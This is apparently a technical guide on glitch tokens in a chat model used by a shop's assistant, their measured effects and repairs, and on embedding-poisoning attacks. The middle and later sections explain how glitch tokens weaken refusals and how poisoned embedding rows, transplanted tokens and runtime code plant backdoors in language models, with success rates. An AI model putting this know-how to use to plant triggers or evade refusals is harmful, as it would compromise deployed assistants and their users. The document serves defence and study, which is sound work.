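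Li and colleagues' results also suggest that behavioural tests catch well-trained tokens. They used the same three tasks as GlitchQuiz and then counted how often the flagged tokens occurred in three large collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. On average, these tokens made up more than 2% of the text, which would not happen if they were all rare. One example is "doesn", which occurs wherever someone writes "doesn't", yet the chatbot model Vicuna-13B spelled it as "hyperion".

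Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures depend largely on the particular token, rather than mainly reflecting a general weakness, because at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes the counting task. But a token that isn't rare in training can still be hard to count, for example because it is long or consists of repeated symbols. The testing conditions may also have added some failures. Tang and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning, which the shop leaves on, and limited every reply to 64 tokens, which could cut off the spelling of a long token.

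The 29,451 figure is therefore best understood as the number of tokens that Qwen3.8-27B handles unreliably in at least one of three short tests. The number of severely under-trained tokens is probably much lower. Land and Bartolo's usual range would give about 250 to 2,500 for a vocabulary of this size, and the rate they found in Qwen1.5 32B would give about 4,000, but both estimates are extrapolated from older models. Examining the flagged tokens' rows in E_in would give a better estimate.

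### Scanning the shop's model

The shop can make that comparison itself because it has the model's files and the two tables are separate. It would compute the length of each of the 248,320 rows in E_in and check whether the 243 padding rows are among the shortest. If they are not, Alibaba may have handled weight decay differently, and the shop should instead rank the rows of E_out by their distance from the padding rows.

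Testing the top 2% with three prompts each takes about 15,000 short replies, compared with 745,000 for GlitchQuiz on the full vocabulary. If most of the candidates fail, as they did in Qwen1.5 32B, the shop should extend the test beyond 2%. It should also keep the row lengths, which would help it notice later if someone deliberately altered a row.

The shop can then run its product names, model numbers and help pages through the tokenizer and look for the flagged tokens. The repetition task is worth running on these few strings even if the rows look normal, because an assistant that cannot copy a product name will confuse customers whatever the cause. An incorrect character count matters much less to customers.

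## What glitch tokens do and how to repair them

A glitch token can make a model miscopy a product name, which is one of the milder results. It can also make the model answer about the wrong thing, repeat itself endlessly, write broken code or refuse less firmly.

### Errors in ordinary use

In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat "Azalera", and it replied "saysay". It spelled "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". Since "ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", German for "examples", the model had apparently learned something about the token's meaning but not its letters. The errors can also vary between replies. Willison (2025) describes a DeepSeek token, " Nameeee", that the model sometimes took for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

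Mistaken identity is harder to notice because the reply is fluent. In the GlitchPatch paper, Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, and "fort awesome", which is made of normal tokens. The model described an icon library when the name had a space and a game about building forts when it didn't. A customer who asks the shop about a kettle whose name contains a glitch token could get a confident answer about a different product.

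Some glitch tokens make a model repeat itself. DeepSeek-V3 repeated "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc", and Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report of an infinite loop in ChatGPT 6. The way software picks output tokens can also cause loops, so a loop alone is weak evidence of a glitch token.

Programmers are more likely than most users to run into glitch tokens, because they join words together to name variables and functions. In Tang and colleagues' tests, 7.6% of programming problems contained a flagged token, compared with 0.6% to 2.7% of questions in three other benchmarks. A program usually fails if the model gets one of these names wrong.

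To measure these effects, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 flagged tokens at random for each of five models and used each token in three practical tasks. The models correctly answered 43.7% of questions about something whose name contained the token, copied 39.5% of sentences exactly and used 52.6% of code identifiers correctly. They failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. If failures on the three tasks were independent, the figure would be about 91%, so the models tend to fail more than one task on the same tokens. The study did not test ordinary strings for comparison, and some of the names may be so obscure that a model would fail on them however it split them.

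Glitch tokens don't affect most conversations. Only 1.9% of the questions in the four benchmarks contained a flagged token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases, and the result improved in five, worsened in two and stayed the same in the rest. Glitch tokens mainly matter when the answer depends on one exact string, such as a model number.

### Weaker refusals

Glitch tokens can also lead a model to answer harmful requests. Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams measured how often this happens, and their results look contradictory.

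| Study | Repair | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* | GlitchEdit | 96.36% | 2.87% |
| *GlitchPatch* | GlitchEdit | 23.4% | 8.8% |
| *GlitchPatch* | GlitchPatch | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The starting points most likely differ because the two papers used different tokens and requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues tested methods of exploiting glitch tokens. For *GlitchPatch*, they drew tokens at random from all those their detection test had flagged, and used them in 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. About a fifth of the flagged tokens in the shop's model fail only at counting characters, and there is little reason to expect those to affect refusals. The 96% figure is therefore closer to what a deliberate attacker can achieve, and the 23% figure is closer to the average effect of a flagged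 token.

The final rates are not comparable between the studies either. GlitchEdit's rate was 2.87% in one and 8.8% in the other, so the lower figure doesn't show that it is the better repair. When both repairs were tested on the same requests, GlitchPatch left fewer unsafe replies.

*GlitchPatch* gives no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, so some of the 23.4% may be requests the models would have answered anyway. But the repair changes the token IDs and not the text, so the 17.3-point drop must come from how the model represents the text. On the shop's model, the rate fell from 22.1% to 4.9%.

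*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the tokens caused unsafe behaviour across model families and tokenizers and affected moderation systems. This is surprising if the cause is one untrained row in one model, because another tokenizer will often split the string differently. Perhaps strings that are rare in one company's training text are also rare in other companies'. The researchers reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

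### How one bad vector affects later layers

The first layer identifies a token only by its row in E_in, and an under-trained row may still point in its random starting direction.

A short row can still cause errors, because most current models rescale the vector at each position before a layer works on it. Suppose a row has two entries, 0.003 and -0.004, so its length is 0.005. Rescaling it to a length of 1 gives 0.6 and -0.8, and its random direction now counts as much as a trained one. Models add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which weakens this effect for the shortest rows. Attention and the feed-forward network then process that direction and add their results to the residual stream, where every later layer uses them. Attention can also spread the error to other positions.

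Measurements fit this account. *GlitchProber* compared 6,425 glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B with the same number of normal ones. Attention weights and feed-forward values differed between the groups, most in the last third of the layers. Fan and colleagues found that the gap grew more in the feed-forward networks than in attention. Feed-forward values tend to get larger in later layers anyway, which may explain some of the growth.

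The disturbance also affects the text after the token. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with better sequences, the model's prediction error on the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8%, although those 32 tokens were unchanged. Accuracy on questions about other parts of the same sentence changed much less, by at most 0.2 points.

These studies show that glitch tokens are accompanied by abnormal internal activity, and that changing only the token IDs or only the internal values often corrects the reply. They do not explain why a particular token produces a particular error. *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* quotes an early conjecture that the model "doesn't know what to do" with tokens that played little part in training. This fits the evidence, but doesn't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute". The explanation for the weaker refusals is also a conjecture.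 Safety training uses mostly ordinary tokens, so refusals may depend on patterns of activity that a glitch token disrupts.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber corrects the feed-forward values while the model runs. It first records these values for a sample of normal tokens to find two groups of neurons (the individual entries in a feed-forward network). One group is active for more than 99% of the normal tokens, and the other is active for none. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a fixed amount to the values in the active group and divides the values in the inactive group. In Llama-2-7B, it changes only layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes very close to the output made the repair less effective.

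The operator needs code that can read and change the model's internal values, which slows the model down. Tang and colleagues measured 9.2% more delay. Fan and colleagues got 11.82 tokens per second from a simple implementation, compared with 66.30 from the original model, so the slowdown depends heavily on the engineering. The corrections can also harm other abilities. In Fan and colleagues' test, Yi-6B's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 40.7% to 11.2%, although the other four models lost less than 2 points.

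GlitchEdit repairs a glitch token by mixing its row in E_in with the rows of one to ten normal neighbours. It tries different proportions and keeps an edit only if the token behaves better. This requires permission to alter the weights but no training, and the edited model runs at its original speed. If a model's input and output tables are tied, the edit also changes the output table, but Qwen3.8-27B's tables are separate. The shop would have to record a new hash for the edited file.

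GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trained branch to the feed-forward networks in later layers. If $W$ is one of the original tables of weights, the model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables that training adjusts, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Fan and colleagues set $r$ to 4. In Llama-2-7B, $W$ has about 45 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 60,000. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. When $\lambda$ is 1, the branch affects the whole prompt, not just the glitch token.

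Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens. However, they trained the branch on those same tokens, using the same repetition prompts that had identified them, so the model may partly have memorised the answers. Benchmark scores barely changed on average, and speed fell by about 5%.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, can do much more damage. *GlitchProber* reports that after Llama-2-7B was trained on 3,000 repetition questions, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, and the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Training on such a narrow task seems to have overwritten other skills.

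### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

A developer could instead stop the tokenizer from producing a glitch token by deleting the merge rule that creates it. The text would then stay in smaller pieces that the model handles well.

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can also break normal tokens, because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, which the model fails to handle correctly. Similarly, deleting the rule that joins "e" and "s" in the toy vocabulary makes "est" impossible, so "lowest" becomes "low", "e", "s" and "t".

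Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge rule of every glitch token in the shop's model. This fixed about 12,000 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (40.73%) but broke about 14,200 of the 218,869 normal ones (6.48%), so the model ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

### GlitchPatch's search

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and edits the IDs it produces. It looks for known glitch tokens and replaces each with other IDs that decode to exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because its ID is not on the list of known glitch tokens.

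The replacement has to come from somewhere, and Tang and colleagues find it in advance with a separate search for each glitch token:

1. List the ways to write the token's bytes using normal vocabulary entries, including entries that played no part in its merges.
2. Test the individual pieces and neighbouring pairs, and keep the eight most promising sequences.
3. Try each sequence in full. Discard it if it fails any of three basic tests of repetition, spelling and counting, and score the rest on 12 further tests.
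4. Check the best sequence on four new tests, and save it only if it passes all of them.

The score in step 3 is a utility. For a glitch token $g$ and a replacement $p$, it is

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

There are $m = 12$ tests, of which the original token passes $m_+$. $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of previously failed tests that now pass, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of previously passed tests that now fail. $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens, at most $B = 8$. The penalties are $\kappa = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. This $\lambda$ is different from the one in GlitchCleaner's switch.

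Suppose the original token passes 6 of the 12 tests. One replacement adds two tokens, fixes five failures and breaks nothing, so its utility is 5/12 - 0 - 0.005, or about 0.41. Another adds one token and fixes all six failures but breaks one test, so its utility is 6/12 - 2/6 - 0.0025, or about 0.16. Both replacements pass 11 tests, but the search ranks the first higher because it breaks nothing. The search keeps the original token unless a replacement's utility is above 0.05. Length has little effect, since even eight extra tokens lower the utility by only 0.02.

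GlitchPatch fixed 87.50% of the glitch tokens in the shop's model by choosing a replacement sequence for each token separately. Applying the same rule to every token fixed far fewer. Substituting the two pieces from the token's last merge fixed 41.86%, and splitting the token into single bytes fixed 51.29%, even with no limit on length.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the glitch tokens (5.00%) have no replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal entries can reproduce within the limits. Another 2,208 have at least one possible replacement but remain unfixed, mostly because no candidate is enough of an improvement.

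### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the same ten models. The second-to-last row covers five of those models, and the last row covers three. Preparation times are for eight high-end GPUs.

| | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must change | Internal values during each run | Rows of E_in | Feed-forward networks, through an added branch | Token IDs in the prompt |
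| Preparation | 2.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 10.4 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Added delay | 9.2% | None | 1.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 24.63% | 58.39% | 70.73% | 85.10% |
| Normal tokens broken, out of 1.58 million | 382 | 182 | 713 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the practical tasks (45.2% before) | 46.8% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Unsafe replies (23.4% before) | 21.2% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 6.1% |

Tang and colleagues, who developed GlitchPatch, ran this comparison, and the older methods did better in tests by their own developers. For example, GlitchProber's original repair rate was 50.06%. That figure covers only repetition, but Tang and colleagues got just 22.9% for GlitchProber when they counted only tokens that fail repetition. The newer models and differences in implementation are therefore more likely than the narrower measure to explain the gap.

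GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because they aren't in its replacement table. A prompt without glitch tokens therefore produces the same IDs as before, and the model gives the same probabilities. This isn't guaranteed for a prompt that contains both kinds of token, since replacing a glitch token can affect the rest of the answer. Two benchmark answers went from right to wrong this way. The other methods also broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000, so GlitchPatch's practical advantage is mostly that the shop needn't retest prompts it doesn't change.

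Fixing more tokens does not always make a model safer. GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe replies.

GlitchPatch has some drawbacks that the table leaves out. The shop must rebuild the replacements whenever it fine-tunes the model or changes the tokenizer, which takes about an hour on eight GPUs for Qwen3.8-27B. The patched prompts are deliberately non-canonical, so they will fail the test that decodes and re-encodes logged IDs. The shop should log the IDs from before and after the replacement. Customers of a hosted service that accepts only text can't use the method, but they may be able to change the string, for example by adding a space.

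### Choosing a repair

The shop should first find out which glitch tokens matter to it, since most of the 29,451 will never appear in a question about kettles. A token matters if it appears in the shop's products, help pages or customer messages, or if it weakens refusals. The choice of repair then depends on whether the string has a legitimate use and whether an equivalent token sequence exists.

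| Situation | Repair |
|---|---|
| The string has no legitimate use in the shop's prompts | Filter it out before the model receives it |
| Customers or help pages need the string, and an equivalent sequence works | Retokenise with GlitchPatch |
| The string is needed, but no equivalent sequence exists or none works | Edit the row in E_in |
| Many important tokens still fail, or the shop plans to fine-tune anyway | Train a gated branch, or include the tokens in broader training |

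Filtering comes first because it needs no access to the model, but it changes the customer's text and would be a poor way to handle a product name. Editing suits the 1,473 tokens without an equivalent sequence, if some text can produce them. A padding row needs no repair, and the server can reject its ID. Retraining comes last because it takes the longest and can damage unrelated abilities.

After any repair, the shop should rerun its tests on whole customer questions with the model's reasoning turned on, and separately check that the assistant still refuses harmful requests.

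## Embedding vectors and how they are poisoned

GlitchEdit repairs a token by rewriting its row in the input table E_in. An attacker with the same access can rewrite a row to do harm. A row in the shop's model has 5,120 numbers, about one in every 5.4 million of the model's parameters, so the change is very small.

### What a row represents

The lookup only copies a row. Training tends to give similar rows to tokens that are used in similar ways. Suppose rows had only two entries, with "kettle" at (0.9, 0.3), "teapot" at (0.8, 0.4) and "refund" at (-0.2, 0.9). The cosine distance from "kettle" is about 0.01 to "teapot" and about 0.90 to "refund". A small distance reflects similar use, but not necessarily similar meaning. "Good" and "bad" may be close because they fit into the same sentences.

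The layers receive only the rows of E_in for the tokens in the sequence. If an attacker changes the row for a rare brand name, the 1,100 vectors for the kettle question stay the same. All the logits also stay the same, because E_out is a separate table. The change takes effect only when the token appears in the prompt or the model writes it in a reply.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by an input called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary data poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, and from adversarial inputs, which cause errors in an unmodified model.

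Researchers usually report two figures for a backdoor. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the attacker's result, and clean accuracy is how accurate the model is on inputs without the trigger. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and barely changes clean accuracy.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings from those based on a property of the text, such as its sentence structure. A rewritten row has an effect only when its own token appears in the text. The attacker could put that token in a comment under the shop's help page, or choose a product name and wait for customers to type it.

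### Three attacks with the same name

Researchers use "embedding poisoning" for at least three different attacks.

| | Rewriting a stored row | Planting a row for a later merger | Altering vectors in the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | An existing token's row | A token in a second model, which someone later combines with the first | The vectors after the lookup |
| Access needed | Model files | Files of the second model | The serving program, or a package that can run code |
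| When harm begins | When the token is in the sequence | After someone combines the vocabularies | While the altered program runs |
| Trace in the stored weights | One changed row | One added or reused row | None |

Some writers also use the phrase for planting misleading documents in a search database, such as the index of the shop's help pages. That database is a separate component with its own vectors.

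### Poisoning a model before fine-tuning

Research on embedding poisoning started with classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned version of BERT. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data, and this fine-tuning might erase the backdoor.

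Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings as triggers because fine-tuning hardly changes the rows of tokens that are rare in its training text. They replaced each trigger's row with the average of the rows for ten words associated with their target category, such as "great" for positive reviews. They also trained the rest of the network on poisoned examples, with a penalty for changes that fine-tuning was likely to reverse.

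After fine-tuning, adding triggers to negative film reviews made the model classify all of them as positive. Accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. The attack also got 96.7% to 100% of toxic messages past a toxicity detector. It was weaker against a spam filter, succeeding 57.8% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's data. Kurita and colleagues suggest this was because the spam emails contained too many other obvious signs of spam.

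The trigger can also be a name that people use innocently. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, the poisoned model classified every negative review with an added name as positive. A company could use this to make a review-sorting model classify any review that mentions its brand as positive.

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 65.0%, but also reduced clean accuracy to 90.1%. This defence is unreliable, because the attack on the toxicity detector still succeeded every time in one test that combined a higher learning rate with smaller batches. Under those settings, replacing the rows without poisoning the rest of the network worked on 38.6% of film reviews, compared with 63.1% for the full attack.

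### Changing a single row

A year later, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that changing one row could be enough to poison a model. They optimised the row of one rare word in BERT models that had already been fine-tuned, and left every other parameter unchanged. They didn't need the victim's data, because they could find a row that worked using passages from Wikipedia.

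The table shows the results of this version of the attack. The success rate is the share of texts from other categories that the model assigned to the attacker's category.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 93.58% | 93.57% | 98.61% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 97.03% | 97.00% | 99.94% |
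| Whether a passage answers a question | 91.56% | 91.56% | 100% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 91.41% | 91.38% | 100% |

Clean accuracy barely changes because a text without the trigger produces the same vectors as before. The drops of 0.01 to 0.03 points probably come from real texts that happen to contain the trigger. On Amazon reviews, a drop of 0.03 points is about 120 of the 400,000 test reviews. By contrast, retraining the whole network on the same unrelated passages lowered accuracy on short film reviews to 62.39%.

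They also rescaled the new row to the length of the old one. Suppose the original row is (0.3, 0.4) and the poisoned one is (-0.4, 0.3). The two are at right angles, but both have a length of 0.5, so a check for unusually long or short rows would not detect the change. To detect this attack, the shop needs the full rows, not just the row lengths it saved during its glitch-token scan.

In a separate experiment, the researchers poisoned a model before its final fine-tuning. After three passes through clean training data, the attack succeeded on 98.3% to 100% of film reviews, even when the attacker had prepared the row using a different collection of reviews. Fine-tuning leaves the rare row almost unchanged, but the attack also depends on the rest of the network responding to that row as before. That may be why larger adjustments weakened Kurita and colleagues' attack.

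### From classifiers to chatbots

A classifier is an easy target because the poisoned row only has to push its result towards one category, whereas a generative model has to produce a whole sequence of tokens. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), newer backdoors make generative models answer harmful requests, slant their opinions or write insecure code. Many of these backdoors change much more than one row.

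An attacker can still control a chatbot's reply by changing one row. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), Yang, Backes and colleagues changed only one token's row in Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023. When the prompt contained that token, the model produced the attacker's chosen sentence exactly in 999 of 1,000 tests.

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives many tokens the same trigger vector. These can include misspellings and translations, so users are more likely to set off the backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of EmbedX on four models in six languages, for both classification and text generation. EmbedX worked across different triggers and persisted better than the methods it was compared with. The attacker needs direct access to the embedding table.

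Poisoned rows can also survive when several parties train copies of a model and combine the results. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack on the rows for rare words that lasted through several rounds of training and combining, both in classifiers and in models that turn one text into another.

### When someone combines two vocabularies

Developers often build a new model by combining existing ones. If the models have different vocabularies, the *base* model needs embedding rows for tokens that only the other model, the *donor*, has. A tokenizer transplant builds these rows from the tokens that both models share. The donor's rows can't be copied directly because each model arranges its vectors differently.

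The transplant tool first approximates the new token's donor row as a weighted sum of the donor's rows for shared tokens. It then applies the same weights to the base model's rows for those tokens. If $d_j$ and $b_j$ are the donor's and base's rows for shared token $j$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight, then

$$x_{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j d_j \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x_{\text{base}} = \sum_j \beta_j b_j$$

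Transplanting a token from a donor model into a base model works well if the shared tokens are arranged similarly in both. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, show that an attacker can exploit differences in the arrangement. They planted a token that the donor hardly ever writes but that the base model writes constantly after the transplant.

For example, suppose a planted token has a weight of 1 on shared token A and -1 on shared token B, and the final vector at the last position is (4, 1) in both models. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with that vector.

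| | Row for A | Row for B | Planted row (A minus B) | Logits of A, B and the planted token | Probability of the planted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.75, 0.6) | (0.05, 0) | 3.8, 3.6, 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Base | (0.8, 0.6) | (-0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, -0.2) | 3.8, -1.6, 5.4 | 83% |

A and B nearly cancel out in the donor but point in different directions in the base. The weights are the same in both, so someone who tests only the donor is unlikely to notice the problem.

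This attack causes harm through the model's output, unlike a backdoor with a trigger in the prompt. Once the transplant activates the attack, ordinary prompts are enough to cause the harm. The attacker also chooses the text the token stands for, which could be an insult, a hidden label or a string that the model repeats until the reply is useless.

### How well the transplant attack works

Liu and colleagues tested 65 donor-base pairs with the default method of a widely used transplant tool. For each pair, they ran 256 prompts from each of three collections and measured the share of replies, each up to 256 tokens long, that contained the planted token.

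In ten of 20 pairs of small models, the base reached a rate of at least 50% on one or more collections while the donor stayed at or below 5%. In two others, the base never wrote the planted token. The attack was most effective when a small base received tokens from a large donor, with a median rate of 93% across 23 pairs, using each pair's worst collection. Adding a token with a random row had no effect in the two pairs tested.

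An attacker could use one donor, Gemma-2-2B, against 13 bases from five model families, but had to plant a separate row for each base. On average across the three collections, the planted token appeared in more than 68% of replies from ten of the bases, and in more than 99% from eight of those ten. It never appeared in more than 3% of the donor's own replies. In a separate test, one donor with five planted tokens affected all five bases it targeted.

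Some of these combined models were too damaged to use even without the attack. In one case, a clean transplant raised the base's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 26 to 596. But six pairs still worked well after a clean transplant, and in each of them the attack reached more than 90% on the worst collection. The attack can also be hard to notice. In one example, an insult appeared in the middle of a mostly readable arithmetic answer, while perplexity was at most 0.5 higher than after a clean transplant.

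### Defences that did not stop it

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the planted token with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. This worked mainly on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. After they trained the model on general instructions, the token appeared in 3% of replies to similar prompts, 70% of replies to maths questions and 99% of continuations of encyclopedia text.

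The two pairs in this experiment were poor examples of a stealthy attack. The planted token had raised perplexity from 43 to 735 in one and from 107 to 447 in the other, so a routine quality test would probably have stopped either model from being released. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning on one kind of text may hide the problem without removing it.

Averaging the combined model with a clean one also failed. The clean model had no row for the planted token, so the merging software copied the combined model's row unchanged, and the token still appeared in nearly every reply.

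Filters that look for unusual rows did little better. The planted rows' distance from the donor's main directions of variation was within the normal range. None of the 20 planted tokens in the small-model tests resembled unused tokens in Land and Bartolo's scan, although the scan flagged five for their short rows.

On their project page, *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest retraining the embedding rows after a transplant, but they did not test this. They studied only transplants that reuse weights without further training. The shop faces this risk if it transplants a vocabulary itself or downloads a model with a transplanted vocabulary.

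### Altering vectors in the running model

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that code inside a downloaded model package can weaken a model's refusals by altering its embedding vectors at run time, without changing the stored weights.

This attack requires the victim to run the attacker's code. That code could also rewrite replies directly or, with enough permissions, send customers' messages to another server. An attacker who only wants harmful text from an open-weight model can download a copy and remove its safeguards.

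The study is therefore better evidence that refusals depend on accurate vectors than that attackers have a new way to break into a server. It also shows that checking only the weights is not enough, because a package with clean weights can still contain malicious code.

### Checking rows and code

The shop needs several checks because these attacks leave evidence in different places.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
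|---|---|---|
| Compare every row with a trusted copy | Rewritten or reused rows | Faults in the trusted copy; backdoors elsewhere in the model |
| Add each rare token to test sentences | Single-token triggers in classifiers | Triggers made of several words; unexpected effects in chatbots |
| Test added tokens before release | Tokens that appear far too often in replies | Tokens that appear only after unusual prompts; ordinary backdoors |
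| Refuse packages that run code | Malicious code in a download | Malicious numbers in the weights |
| Verify the running program | Changes made after installation | Changes that affect only rare inputs; an attacker who can falsify the check |

For the first check, the shop subtracts each of the 248,320 rows in E_in from the same row in Alibaba's original release. Every difference should be zero if the shop uses the original model. A file hash would also reveal a change, but not which row it affects. If only one row is wrong, the shop can copy the original row back. It should compare E_out the same way.

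Fine-tuned models are harder to check because ordinary fine-tuning changes many rows. However, it should leave rare tokens' rows almost unchanged, so a large change to one of them is suspicious, particularly if common tokens' rows changed much less. The shop should also look for groups of unrelated tokens with nearly identical rows, which could reveal an attack like EmbedX. Similarity alone doesn't prove tampering, because padding and unused rows may also resemble one another.

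An attacker can plant a token in a slot that the developer reserved for later use. This leaves the vocabulary size unchanged, so counting entries is not enough to detect the token.

If the owner of a classifier has no trusted copy, they can add each rare token in turn to a set of test sentences. A token that pushes nearly all of them into the same category is probably a trigger. Kurita and colleagues and the 2021 paper on single rows both recommend a version of this test. In Kurita and colleagues' trial, the triggers stood out clearly in the sentiment and toxicity models but less so in the spam filter. The test is less useful for the shop's assistant, because a backdoor could change its replies in many ways.

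After a transplant, Liu and colleagues recommend comparing how often each token appears before and after. The tests should include nearly empty prompts and several sampling settings. They also prove a limit on how often a new token can appear. Suppose its probability reaches $q$ at less than a fraction $\delta$ of tested positions, and real prompts are no worse than the test prompts. In a reply of $T$ tokens, the chance of the token appearing at least once is then at most

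$$1-(1-q)^T+\delta T$$

If $q$ and $\delta$ are both 0.0001 and the reply has 256 tokens, the limit is about 5%. To be reasonably confident that $\delta$ is that low, the shop would need about 30,000 independent test positions without a single failure. The guarantee weakens as replies get longer, and at 10,000 tokens $\delta T$ alone equals 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out. Qwen's reasoning can run that long, so the shop would need a much stricter test.

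Refusing code in model packages is simpler. The shop can turn off custom code in its loading software and use a file format for weights that stores only numbers. It may then be unable to run a model with a new design until the software supports that design.

The shop should install its serving program from a trusted source and compare the running program with the trusted copy. It can also send token IDs through the server and check the resulting vectors against the stored rows. The comparison should run on a separate machine where possible, because someone who controls the server could make it return the expected vectors during the test.

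Even a perfect match between the rows would not rule out a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues) describes one that is triggered by the positions of tokens and needs no special word. Other backdoors are in the layers, where unusual attention patterns can sometimes reveal a trigger. If the shop suspects such a backdoor, it could replace the model with a trusted copy or try a removal method such as BEEAR. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* explains, BEEAR looks for changes to the internal vectors that cause harmful behaviour, then trains the model to respond safely despite them.

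## How attention combines information

The lookup in E_in gives "return" the same vector in every prompt, so it can't connect the word to a kettle or to a deadline. In a standard transformer layer, attention is the only part that moves information between positions. When the assistant starts its answer, the vector at the last position represents only a template token. By the final layer, that vector has to include the return period from the policy, which appears hundreds of tokens earlier.

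### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer has several heads, which all do the same calculation with different trained weights. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with another position's key, and the result determines how much information it copies from the other position's value.

To update position $i$, the head follows four steps:

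1. Take the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position, and divide each result by a fixed number. These are the scores.
2. Set the scores of all positions after $i$ to minus infinity. This is the causal mask.
3. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each position's value by its weight and add up the results.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this version of attention. In symbols, it is

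$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$. The head computes them by multiplying the vectors at those positions by three trained tables, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The score is $s_{ij}$, the attention weight is $a_{ij}$, the head's output is $o_i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The index $l$ runs over every position up to and including $i$.

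Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$. Queries and keys in Qwen3.8-27B's full-attention layers have 256 entries, so unscaled scores would typically differ by 16 or more. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected this would make training very slow.

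During training, the model processes a whole passage at once, and the mask keeps each position from using the tokens it is supposed to predict. In the shop's prompt, the mask also keeps the comments from changing the vectors at the policy's positions, because the comments come after the policy. The comments can only take attention weight away from the policy at positions that come after both.

### How positions compete for weight

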